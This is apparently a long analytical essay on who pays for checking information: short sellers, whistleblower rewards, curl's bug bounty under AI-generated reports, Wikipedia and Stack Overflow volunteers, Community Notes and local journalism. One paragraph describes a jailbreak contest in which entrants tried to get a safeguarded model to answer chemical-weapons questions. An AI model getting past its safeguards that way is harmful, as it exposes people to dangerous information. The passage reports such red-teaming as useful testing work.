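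CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* describes a broader test by Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas. In about a third of fraud campaigns, the share price fell and rebounded within five days. But in the long run, these companies' shares did about as badly as those of the other targets, and the researchers found no systematic evidence that short sellers had rushed to buy back. Shares that had been heavily shorted before the report did 25 percentage points worse over the following year than those that had been lightly shorted. This suggests that short sellers who bet heavily usually had better evidence.

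A quick rebound in a company's share price doesn't prove that a report against it was false. In August 2019, the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11 percent and then recovered. In December 2020, the company paid $200 million to settle SEC charges on related issues.

The main safeguard against false reports is that short sellers must be right now if they want investors to believe their next report. Brendel and Ryans found no sign that anonymous reports led to different outcomes, but their sample included only short sellers who had published more than once. A pseudonym can earn a reputation through repeated use. Readers have good reason to distrust posts by someone who posts once and disappears, because that person has no reputation to lose.

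Companies can also misuse the courts to silence accurate critics. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, 6 percent of reports led to a lawsuit or the threat of one. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers* reports 24 lawsuits over 1,100 publications from 2018 to 2025. None of the suing companies' shares recovered against the wider market in the long run. Grizzly Research, which did the count, is a short seller and has an interest in that conclusion.

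### Paying insiders

Whistleblower rewards go to people who already have the access that short sellers lack. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. In the year to September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, and suits of this kind brought in more than $2.4 billion.

The SEC has run a similar scheme since 2011 for violations of securities law. When penalties exceed $1 million, it pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

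Rewards have to make up for serious risks. Of the whistleblowing employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Suppose exposing a fraud would cost an employee $1 million in future earnings, and the employee sees a 30 percent chance of receiving 20 percent of the recovery. The recovery would have to exceed about $16.7 million for the expected reward to cover the lost earnings. Successful whistleblowers in false-claims suits received an average of $46.7 million in the study by Dyck and colleagues, but these frauds were at very large companies.

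Rewards seem to expose more frauds. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and false-claims rewards are therefore common, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for several differences between industries, though healthcare may differ in other ways. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), also found that the rewards did not increase frivolous suits. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis later estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements over Medicare fraud had saved the programme nearly $19 billion by deterring similar conduct. He studied successful cases, so the average suit probably deters less.

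An employee of an AI developer could qualify for an SEC award by showing that the company had misled its investors about a model's safety, but not by showing only that it had misled the public.

### Paying for errors in research papers

The University of Bern's ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers bounties for finding errors in scientific papers. False claims in science seldom lead to fines that could be shared with the person who exposed them, so the programme needs its own funding. It began in 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs to cover about 100 papers over four years. A reviewer can earn up to 1,000 francs for examining a paper's data, code and text, and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds no more than minor errors.

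Careful reviewers who find nothing still receive the basic fee, so they are less tempted to exaggerate small faults. ERROR published only a few reviews in its first year, and the first found only minor errors. Authors have to agree to take part, and those with something to hide are unlikely to. ERROR may therefore be more useful for estimating how often honest scientists make mistakes than for catching fraud.

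### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program that moves data across the internet. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain about thirty billion copies of it. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security faults. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, rewards ranged from $500 for a minor fault to $10,000 for a critical one. The project's sponsors funded them at first, and an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty later took over.

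The programme worked well for several years. It paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,200 each. Roughly 15 percent of reports were valid, and the team could usually dismiss the bad ones quickly.

AI made bad reports look much better. In December 2023 the team received a neat report of a memory fault with a proposed repair. Stenberg read the code three times before asking the reporter for details, and needed several more exchanges to establish that the fault didn't exist. A report in May 2025 described a function that curl doesn't contain and included invented output from a debugging tool. During 2025 the confirmation rate fell below 5 percent, so the team had to examine more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from about seven.

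A report with a 2 percent chance of earning $500 is worth $10 to its sender. Few people would spend a day writing a plausible report for that, but with AI it took minutes. The project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts, though public ridicule helped a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

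Bounties can't be the whole explanation, because other free software projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports over the same period.

### When good reports became the burden

Reports fell at first but came back in March 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the new rate at about double that of 2025, with 15 or 16 percent of reports confirmed. Nearly all the new reports involved AI, and invented faults had almost disappeared. Ending the bounty may have driven away careless reporters. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and people from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

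Good reports take more work to handle than bad ones, because the team has to confirm the fault, judge how serious it is, fix it, find out when it first appeared and publish a warning. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessment alone takes hours to days per report. That spring he was spending almost all his working time on the reports.

To recover, the team refused all vulnerability reports in July but promised to keep supporting paying customers (Stenberg, *What the bliss taught us*, 2026). No additional companies bought support contracts. Some may have judged the risk small, but free-riding could also explain this, since users who pay nothing still get the repairs.

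By late October the project was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. That month's release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. From 26 October the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026) calls this change part of "a survival strategy" in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Attackers can now read about these vulnerabilities before a fix is ready, but volunteers can help assess and fix them.

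The project also asked Anthropic to scan its code after the company found the serious vulnerability. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, while 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. In that last case, the suggested repair would have created the reported vulnerability. Users had never run into many of the bugs. The 11 percent confirmation rate is partly due to the team's decision to set a higher bar, but Stenberg may withdraw from the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

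By Stenberg's latest count, in his letter of 21 November 2026, reports had fallen to eight in a week, none of them a real vulnerability. More than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a project record, and public reports had given newcomers more to work on. The project still pays no bounty. Rewards for finding faults made sense when searching took scarce human effort. A sponsor who wants to make curl safer today would probably do more good by paying people to assess and repair the faults that AI finds.

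### Entry deposits as a filter

A reader's comment under Brockmeier's article proposes charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one the team accepts. A reporter would then gain $10 if the report was accepted and lose $10 if it wasn't, so one who cared only about money would submit only if the chance of acceptance was at least even. The fee would have kept out most bad reports, but also many honest ones that were hard to judge.

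The deposit has to be set in proportion to the reward. With a $500 bounty and a $10 deposit that the team returns for valid reports, submitting a report is profitable on average whenever its chance of acceptance is above 2 percent, so the deposit deters very few weak reports. Raising that threshold to 20 percent would take a deposit of $125.

Stenberg has rejected entry fees because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away. A project that keeps the deposits on rejected reports also earns money by rejecting them, so an outside body should hold the deposits. Deposits would have done little about the flood of reports in 2026, when most reports described something real.

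### Bounties for faults in AI systems

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended in 2020 that developers try offering bounties for finding bias and safety faults. Twitter ran an early contest of this kind in 2021 and awarded the first prize of $3,500 to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that the company's photo-cropping software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a contest to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Entrants had to get a protected model to answer questions about chemical weapons across eight levels. Four of the 339 participants completed all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. This kind of fault suits a bounty because an entrant can demonstrate it and the developer wants to know about it. But Anthropic also chose the questions and judged the answers, so the contest couldn't test claims that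 the company didn't want tested.

Reports of ordinary wrong answers are harder to reward. A chatbot produces so many that paying for each one would attract endless trivial reports, as curl's experience suggests. A better scheme would pay for reports of patterns of errors. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot gets at least 10 percent of questions about children's doses wrong. A referee could ask it 100 new questions of that kind and pay the pharmacist if it gets six or more wrong. The pharmacist would be paid about 94 percent of the time if the true error rate is 10 percent, but less than 2 percent of the time if it is only 2 percent. The referee has to know the right answers, and the reward or a deposit has to cover the cost of the test.

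Short sellers can't easily profit from exposing a developer whose shares don't trade publicly, and even at a listed company, a false claim about one product may hardly affect the share price. Whistleblower awards depend on large penalties. If a chatbot gives bad farming advice in a language that few paying customers speak, farmers may suffer serious losses, but investors, regulators and developers have little financial reason to pay for finding the error.

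## Volunteers who check online content

Volunteers correct some of the errors that nobody has a financial reason to fix. If an article in any of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions gives farmers the wrong planting season, a reader who knows the right one can correct it in a minute. But very few readers edit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read the encyclopedia each month and about 273,000 edit it, or roughly one in 5,500.

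### Why people check without pay

In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) writes that most editors start as readers who notice a mistake or a gap in an article and click "edit". Henner, who once chaired the foundation's board, adds that many volunteers keep going because they can see that people read their work.

A natural experiment supports this. In October 2005 China blocked Wikipedia, and the Chinese edition lost most of its readers on the mainland. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that editors outside the mainland, who could still use the site, cut their contributions by about 43 percent on average. They did so apparently because they valued having readers and colleagues, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma each remaining volunteer has more reason to act when others leave.

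Recognition also helps keep volunteers. When the economist Jana Gallus gave randomly chosen newcomers to German Wikipedia a purely symbolic award, the share still editing a month later rose by about 20 percent. A sense of belonging may also keep people on a site. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found activity fell on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch, with no comparable fall on Reddit, where people come more for each other's company.

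### How Wikipedia checks an edit

Most edits to English Wikipedia appear immediately, and people check them afterwards. A program called ClueBot NG undoes obvious vandalism, often within seconds. Volunteers called patrollers watch a public feed of recent changes for whatever the program misses. Because the site keeps every earlier version, undoing an edit takes one click, which is usually less work than making it.

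Wikipedia also requires anyone who wants to keep a challenged statement to cite a reliable published source. Anonymous editors can therefore settle a dispute without knowing who is the expert, but someone still has to check whether the source supports the statement.

New articles go through a separate review, and search engines can't list them until a reviewer approves them or 90 days pass. An editor who thinks an article doesn't belong can nominate it for deletion. Anyone may then argue for or against deleting it, usually for a week, before an experienced editor judges which side has the better case. If ten people spend 15 minutes each, the debate takes two and a half hours of volunteers' time, even if a chatbot wrote the article in a minute.

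### Rules on AI-written text

Patrollers can often spot a vandal's edit at a glance, but a chatbot's article looks finished and may cite books that don't exist. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed to let administrators delete articles that were obviously machine-written and unchecked without the usual week of discussion, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Signs of such articles include invented references and phrases addressed to the chatbot's user.

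On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia's editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had covered only articles generated from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, or to translate articles from other editions if they know the language well enough to check the result.

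The best-known measurement of AI text in new articles comes from 2024, when Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff set detectors to wrongly flag only 1 percent of older, human-written articles. The detectors flagged just over 5 percent of a sample of English articles created that August, so at least 4 percent were probably AI-written. That figure is now out of date, and detectors can miss AI text that a person has reworked.

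The evidence on patrollers' workload is mostly testimony. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" as more and more reports to administrators concerned AI. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost 25 years of editing, found that the share of active editors who do this kind of work, on policy and administration pages, fell from nearly 10 percent at its peak to 3.5 percent in June 2025. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the study counts 18 billion edits, more than ten times as many as Wikipedia records. But the Wikimedia Foundation also reports that the community isn't gaining new administrators fast enough.

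### Fewer visits from search engines

AI gives volunteers more text to check, and it also answers questions that used to bring people to Wikipedia. Nearly 90 percent of the site's visitors have historically arrived through Google. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how traffic changed after Google began showing AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German and French versions, because Google did not yet show the summaries by default in Germany or France. By December, visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen by about 5 percent relative to the others, or some 100 million visits a month.

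Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers account for the whole effect, their visits from search engines fell by 12 to 14 percent. The study ends in 2024, before AI search became as common as it is now. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, a figure Pew Research Center repeats. The foundation blamed chatbots and search summaries, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

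There is less evidence that AI has reduced editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's launch, views and edits hardly changed for the articles that resembled its output and rose for the others, so ChatGPT may have prevented some growth without causing a fall. Reeves and colleagues found that edits to policy pages dropped by more than 20 percent relative to article edits when ChatGPT appeared, but they saw no lasting change in the trend. Their method can't detect a decline that affected articles and policy pages equally.

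Recruitment was also falling long before ChatGPT. Henner reports that new registrations dropped from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and thinks young people's preference for scrolling through short items on their phones matters more than AI. The foundation hopes to find new readers outside search engines, but these readers may be harder to recruit. Matsui notes in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Lingual Dynamics of Wikipedia Sharing and Contribution* that in earlier research, attention from social media rarely led to edits.

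### How the two pressures combine

Suppose a site has 2,000 patrollers and 40,000 suspicious edits a month, or 20 edits each. Every month 100 readers join the patrol. Three percent of the patrollers (60 people) leave for reasons of their own, and one more leaves exhausted for every 1,000 edits that the group has to check (40 people). Arrivals and departures balance, so the group keeps its size. In general, the number of patrollers settles at

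(recruits − edits ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.03.

Now suppose AI answers reduce visits, and therefore recruits, by a fifth, while AI-written text adds a fifth to the suspicious edits.

| | Recruits a month | Edits people must check | Patrollers in the long run | Edits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Fewer visits only | 80 | 40,000 | 1,333 | 30 |
| More AI text only | 100 | 48,000 | 1,733 | 28 |
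| Both | 80 | 48,000 | 1,067 | 45 |
| Both, but software checks half | 80 | 24,000 | 1,867 | 13 |

Each patroller's load more than doubles after two changes of 20 percent. If suspicious edits reached 80,000 a month, exhaustion alone would drive out as many people as joined, and the patrol would eventually disappear. But the group would take almost two years to shrink halfway to its new size, so a one-year study could easily miss the problem.

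The assumption about exhaustion is a guess, and real patrollers might respond to a backlog by checking less carefully instead of leaving. But the last row suggests that good software could make up for both pressures. Wikipedia already relies heavily on such software. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that when ClueBot NG went offline for periods in 2011, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, although people eventually undid them.

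The foundation's current targets for new tools are more modest than the example. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) says volunteers should be able to act 20 percent faster against persistent abusers and 10 percent faster against bursts of vandalism. Neither target covers the slowest part of checking an AI-written article, which is finding out whether its sources exist and support the text. A language model could do much of that work by opening each source and flagging mismatches for a person to judge.

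### What happened to Stack Overflow

Programmers on Stack Overflow check answers in public by voting them up or down and pointing out mistakes. People whose answers prove useful earn reputation points. Days after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the site banned AI-written answers because they looked good, were often wrong and took volunteers too long to check. In June 2023, many moderators went on strike after the company told them to stop removing most suspected AI posts. The strike ended that August, after the company negotiated with them.

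Stack Overflow was losing questions at the same time. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. Two of the sites served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. Posts on Stack Overflow fell relative to these sites, by an average of 15 percent over six months and by 25 percent by the end. Experts cut back about as much as beginners, and the remaining posts got similar votes to earlier ones, so the site was losing good material as well as bad.

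Since then the decline has become much steeper. Programmers asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. AI isn't the only cause, since questions had been falling for years and newcomers had long complained of hostile treatment. But the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, compared with about 109,000 in 2025.

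If chatbots handle the easy questions, experts have more time for the hard ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent. Han and colleagues found that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from 33 to 7 percent of the total over three years, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

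Advanced questions make up a rising share of the total, but their number has fallen sharply. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, it received about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025. Some of the missing questions presumably went to chatbots, which may have answered them well. But other programmers can't see a chatbot's private answers, so they can't correct them for the next person. *Coding Alone?* describes a similar change on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, where developers' output has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments.

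### Community Notes and its AI writers

Volunteers on the social network X write notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple majority would favour the larger political camp, so X's software treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term captures approval that comes from shared politics. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is high enough without that term, which usually means that people who tend to disagree with each other have to like it.

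The notes that appear are generally good. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But no note ever appears on 91 percent of the posts for which somebody proposes one. When notes do appear, they have historically come after about 80 percent of the post's likes, replies and other engagement.

X has allowed AI programs to write Community Notes since July 2025. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites early evidence that they outperform the average human writer, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a report that eight of them now write half of all notes. Volunteers' ratings still determine which notes appear, so ratings have become the scarce resource. Suppose X needs 20 ratings to decide whether to show a note, and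 volunteers supply 100,000 a month, enough for 5,000 notes. If AI writers raise the number of notes to 10,000 and volunteers spread their ratings evenly, each note gets ten ratings and X can't decide on any of them.

AI could rate the notes too, but if the writing and rating models made the same mistake, it could reach readers without any person noticing. X is also trying a procedure that uses volunteers' time better. An AI model drafts a note on a flagged post and then revises it in response to people's feedback, so a flawed draft can be improved rather than discarded.

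### Who should pay

AI companies rely on this unpaid work to train their models and to answer users' questions. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles for free, even for profit, so the foundation sells companies fast, reliable access to well-organised data through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, around 4 percent of the foundation's income. Most of the rest comes from donations, many of them raised through banners that only visitors to the site see. According to Pew, bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, about half as often as people did. The foundation plans to move more commercial bots to the paid service.

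Reddit has earned more from licensing, $36 million in one quarter according to PPC Land, but the money goes to the company, not its volunteer moderators. After Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete their answers in protest. Stack Overflow now has little bargaining power because its existing answers carry an open licence and it receives few new questions.

A company that pays for Wikipedia's upkeep also benefits its competitors, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Charging for better access partly solves this, since the Wikimedia Foundation can withhold the service from companies that don't pay. But the price reflects how convenient the data is to use, not the value of the volunteers' checking. In King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, Neal Reeves, who led the study of Wikipedia's 25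 years, calls for a "new social contract" that would give such sites more power over their material while still letting AI companies train on it.

A compulsory levy on large AI developers would address free-riding more directly. A similar levy on listed companies funds the American board that inspects auditors. Somebody would have to decide which sites deserved the money, and politicians might favour sites that made them look good. Still, the companies that profit most from volunteers' checking would bear some of its cost.

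Paying volunteers for each edit could backfire. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, offering a small payment almost halved the share of women willing to become blood donors, but it had no clear effect on men. Payment per edit would also reward trivial changes. It would be safer to spend the money on software, legal protection and help for newcomers, which make volunteers' work easier without changing why they do it.

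AI companies could also send visitors to the sites whose content they use. The Wikimedia Foundation wants at least four companies to feature its content prominently and credit it. Credit alone will probably recruit few editors, since people seldom click the sources in Google's summaries. Many editors started because they noticed a mistake, so a chatbot could do more by offering users a link to the relevant Wikipedia page when they point out a mistake that came from there.

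## Investigative journalism and fact-checking

Wikipedia's volunteers rely on published sources, so someone else has to find and publish the facts first. When a company or an official wants to keep those facts secret, the job often falls to an investigative reporter. The economist James Hamilton, who studied 12,000 entries to an American prize for investigative reporting, says in CJR's *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017) that the average entry took six months to produce.

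### How advertising paid for investigations

Readers mostly bought investigations as part of a newspaper that also had sport, weather and job advertisements, and advertisers paid most of the cost. In 2000, American newspapers earned nearly $20 billion from classified advertisements. Most cities had only one daily paper by then, so that paper could charge far more for a classified advertisement than it cost to print.

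Suppose an investigation costs $250,000 and attracts 300 new subscribers, each worth $200 a year. It brings in $60,000 in its first year and loses $190,000. A paper that makes $5 million a year from classifieds can afford this, and its owner may accept the loss to win prizes or local standing, or out of conviction.

Craigslist, which began in San Francisco in 1995, published most classifieds for free and had no newsroom to support. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist* (2016), it cost about a thousand newspapers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2023) used the site's gradual spread across the country to compare papers that relied heavily on classifieds with papers that didn't. After Craigslist arrived, the papers that relied heavily on classifieds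 cut newsroom staff, including editors who covered politics, and published less political news. They also lost readers, especially those most interested in politics.

Google and Facebook later took much of the remaining advertising. American newspapers' advertising income fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022.

### What a successful investigation is worth

Hamilton has tried to measure what the public gains from investigations. In an article for *Nieman Reports*, he examines a 1998 series in *The Washington Post*, which found that police in Washington killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. At least nine people worked on the series over about eight months, and it cost an estimated $487,000 in 2013 prices.

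The police chief then tightened the rules on shooting and added 100,000 hours of training. Police killed 12 people in 1998 and four in 1999. Hamilton valued each of the eight avoided deaths at $9.2 million, the figure federal regulators used, which gives $73.6 million. Subtracting $4.2 million for the training leaves $69.4 million, or more than $140 for every dollar the newspaper spent.

The weakest step is crediting the series with the whole fall in deaths, because 1998 may have been an unusually bad year, although deaths fell further in 2000, to one. If the series prevented only two deaths in 1999, the benefit was still about $29 per dollar spent. Hamilton also chose investigations that had changed something, so his estimates show how valuable a successful investigation can be rather than the value of an average one. Nearly 15 percent of the prize entries reported leading to investigations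 by others, and slightly more than 1 percent reported leading to new laws.

The *Post* could collect very little of this value, because residents faced a lower risk of being shot whether or not they bought the paper. Hamilton's other main example, a North Carolina series on killings by people on probation, cost $216,500 and produced an estimated $287 in benefits per dollar spent, but only 6 percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. If the paper had captured a tenth of the benefit, it could have nearly doubled its newsroom.

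Competitors can repeat a newspaper's story for almost nothing, since copyright doesn't protect facts. The newspaper earns only what the story brings in, whereas a short seller can profit from a discovery by betting against the company's stock before publishing it.

### What happens after a newspaper closes

Newspapers may also prevent some misconduct just by being there. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) looks for this effect in the interest that American local governments pay on their bonds. If lenders expect a government to waste more money when nobody is watching it, they should charge it more. The study covers 204 closures of daily papers between 1996 and 2015, in counties that had three or fewer papers.

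From three years after a newspaper closure, interest rates were about 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points) higher on new bonds, and about 11 basis points higher on those that a government repays from a particular project's income. Gao and colleagues estimate the cost at $650,000 for an average issue of $65 million lasting ten years, based on an increase of ten basis points. An increase of 5.5 basis points would cost about $360,000.

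A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and raise the local government's borrowing rates, so Gao and colleagues compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own. Borrowing rates rose 7.3 basis points more in the counties with closures. Closures had no significant effect in counties with many newspapers, where others could still cover the government. Craigslist's arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised rates by four to six basis points.

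These checks make a causal effect likely, but they leave some doubt. A county can decline while its neighbour prospers. The Craigslist test also assumes that the site affected borrowing only by closing papers, but Djourelova and colleagues show that it weakened political coverage at papers that survived. The test's estimate of the effect of closures may therefore include some of the harm done by thinner reporting. Of the 296 papers that left the data, 152 had only cut back to fewer than four issues a week, though leaving them out doesn't change the main results much.

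Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends the finding to the whole country, but its total is much less reliable. It covers about 2,000 counties without a newspaper, most of which Gao and colleagues left out because they had no daily at any time in the original study. Rebuild Local News also campaigns for subsidies to local journalism, so it has an interest in a large figure.

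Companies also seem to break more rules after a local newspaper closes. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, examined 26,450 federal violations at the local facilities of listed companies from 2000 to 2017. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The data include only violations that regulators caught, so actual misconduct may have risen by more if regulators lose tips when reporters leave.

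A local paper may be a poor watchdog if it depends on advertising from the company it ought to investigate, or if its readers work there. Gao and colleagues cite the chemical company DuPont, whose toxic pollution the local press played down.

### How much reporting is left

About 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Nearly 900 of them are dailies. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 papers closed. There are now 238 counties with no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) estimates that the country has the equivalent of 7.8 full-time local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. In Canada, more than 500 local news outlets closed between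 2008 and 2024.

Much of what disappeared when newspapers closed was not verification. Before closing, the papers that Gao and colleagues studied each published about 150 articles a year that mentioned government budgets and about 750 that mentioned football. Hamilton's 12,000 prize entries cover 32 years, or about 375 a year nationwide. At $250,000 each, a typical cost for the large investigations he examined, they would total about $94 million a year, or 0.2 percent of newspapers' advertising income in 2005. Many investigations are never entered in contests, but even ten times as much would be only about 2 percent of that income.

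Routine reporting shows journalists where to investigate, so it matters even if investigations look cheap enough for donors to fund without rescuing newspapers. Bell, a small city near Los Angeles, lost its newspaper in the late 1990s. Its city manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed it in 2010. Officials had approved the pay rises at public meetings. A reporter at those meetings could have caught the problem years earlier, without a six-month investigation.

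### Fact-checkers and Meta's money

Fact-checkers usually start with a claim that is already public, such as a politician's statistic or a viral photograph, and publish a verdict with the evidence. The International Fact-Checking Network, their main professional body, requires members to document their work so that others can repeat it. In its 2025 survey, 96 percent of organisations said they had no paywall on any fact-check, which is good for readers but leaves the organisations with almost nothing to sell.

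Meta, which owns Facebook, became the largest customer for fact-checking. From 2016 it paid outside organisations to rate posts, and it showed posts rated false to fewer people. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* counted nearly 160 fact-checking projects in the programme in early 2025, about a third of the world total. Meta also decided what the fact-checkers were paid to check, and it exempted politicians' own posts.

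On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States (Poynter, 2025). Meta replaced it with a volunteer system like X's Community Notes. The programme continued elsewhere, but its share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from an average of 45.5 percent in 2024 to 34.3 percent in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that those affected included the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, for which Meta had been the main source of income.

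Of the organisations in the network's survey, 38 percent cut staff during 2025 and 76 percent called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. More than half relied on a single source for at least half their revenue. The organisations also covered fewer subjects, with the share checking claims about climate science falling from 75 to 55.5 percent. Yet 62 percent said their audience had grown, so a lack of demand does not explain the financial trouble.

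The number of active fact-checking projects has fallen only slightly so far. The 437 projects active in mid-2026 were 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak (PolitiFact, 2026). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, according to Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters' Lab 2026 census* (2026). A count of projects can miss a loss of capacity, because a team that shrinks from ten people to three still counts as one project.

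### What AI changes for newsrooms

AI could further reduce what a newspaper earns from an investigation. A chatbot or an AI summary in Google can give readers the findings, and few then visit the paper's site. Web traffic to 100 of the largest American newspapers fell by more than 45 percent in the four years to 2025, according to the Medill Local News Initiative. AI can't explain all of this decline, which began before Google widely introduced its summaries in 2024.

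AI makes some investigations much faster. Suppose a reporter obtains 20,000 pages of contracts and needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. If a model picks out 500 suspicious pages, the reporter can read those in 17 hours. The model may miss something important, but its false alarms do little harm, because the reporter checks every flagged page against the original. Software could also search the minutes of thousands of council meetings that no reporter attends.

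Somebody still has to obtain the documents. In Bell, the *Los Angeles Times* had to request the salary contracts. Hamilton found that local newspapers' requests to 14 federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, had fallen by nearly half. A model can draft such a request in seconds, but a small paper may not be able to afford a lawyer when an agency refuses.

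Newsrooms can also pass on AI's mistakes. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list from an outside supplier that included nonexistent books. A writer had used AI to compile it and hadn't checked the result. 53 percent of fact-checkers said they had built AI tools into their work by the end of 2025, and 5 percent used none, down from 20 percent a year earlier. Translation and searching are fairly safe uses if a person reads the original source. A fact-checker who asks a model whether a claim is true may repeat the claimant's error if the claimant used a similar model.

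### Who could pay instead

None of the replacement funding sources comes close to the roughly $40 billion a year in advertising that newspapers lost, but they don't need to if the aim is only to pay for checking.

| Source of money | Example | Approximate sum a year | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Press Forward, a group of American foundations | $100 million | Donors |
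| Public subsidy | American state and local policies for 2026 | $74 million | Legislators |
| AI licensing | News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI | $50 million | AI developers |
| Readers | The Baltimore Banner's 82,000 subscribers | Not known | Many individuals |

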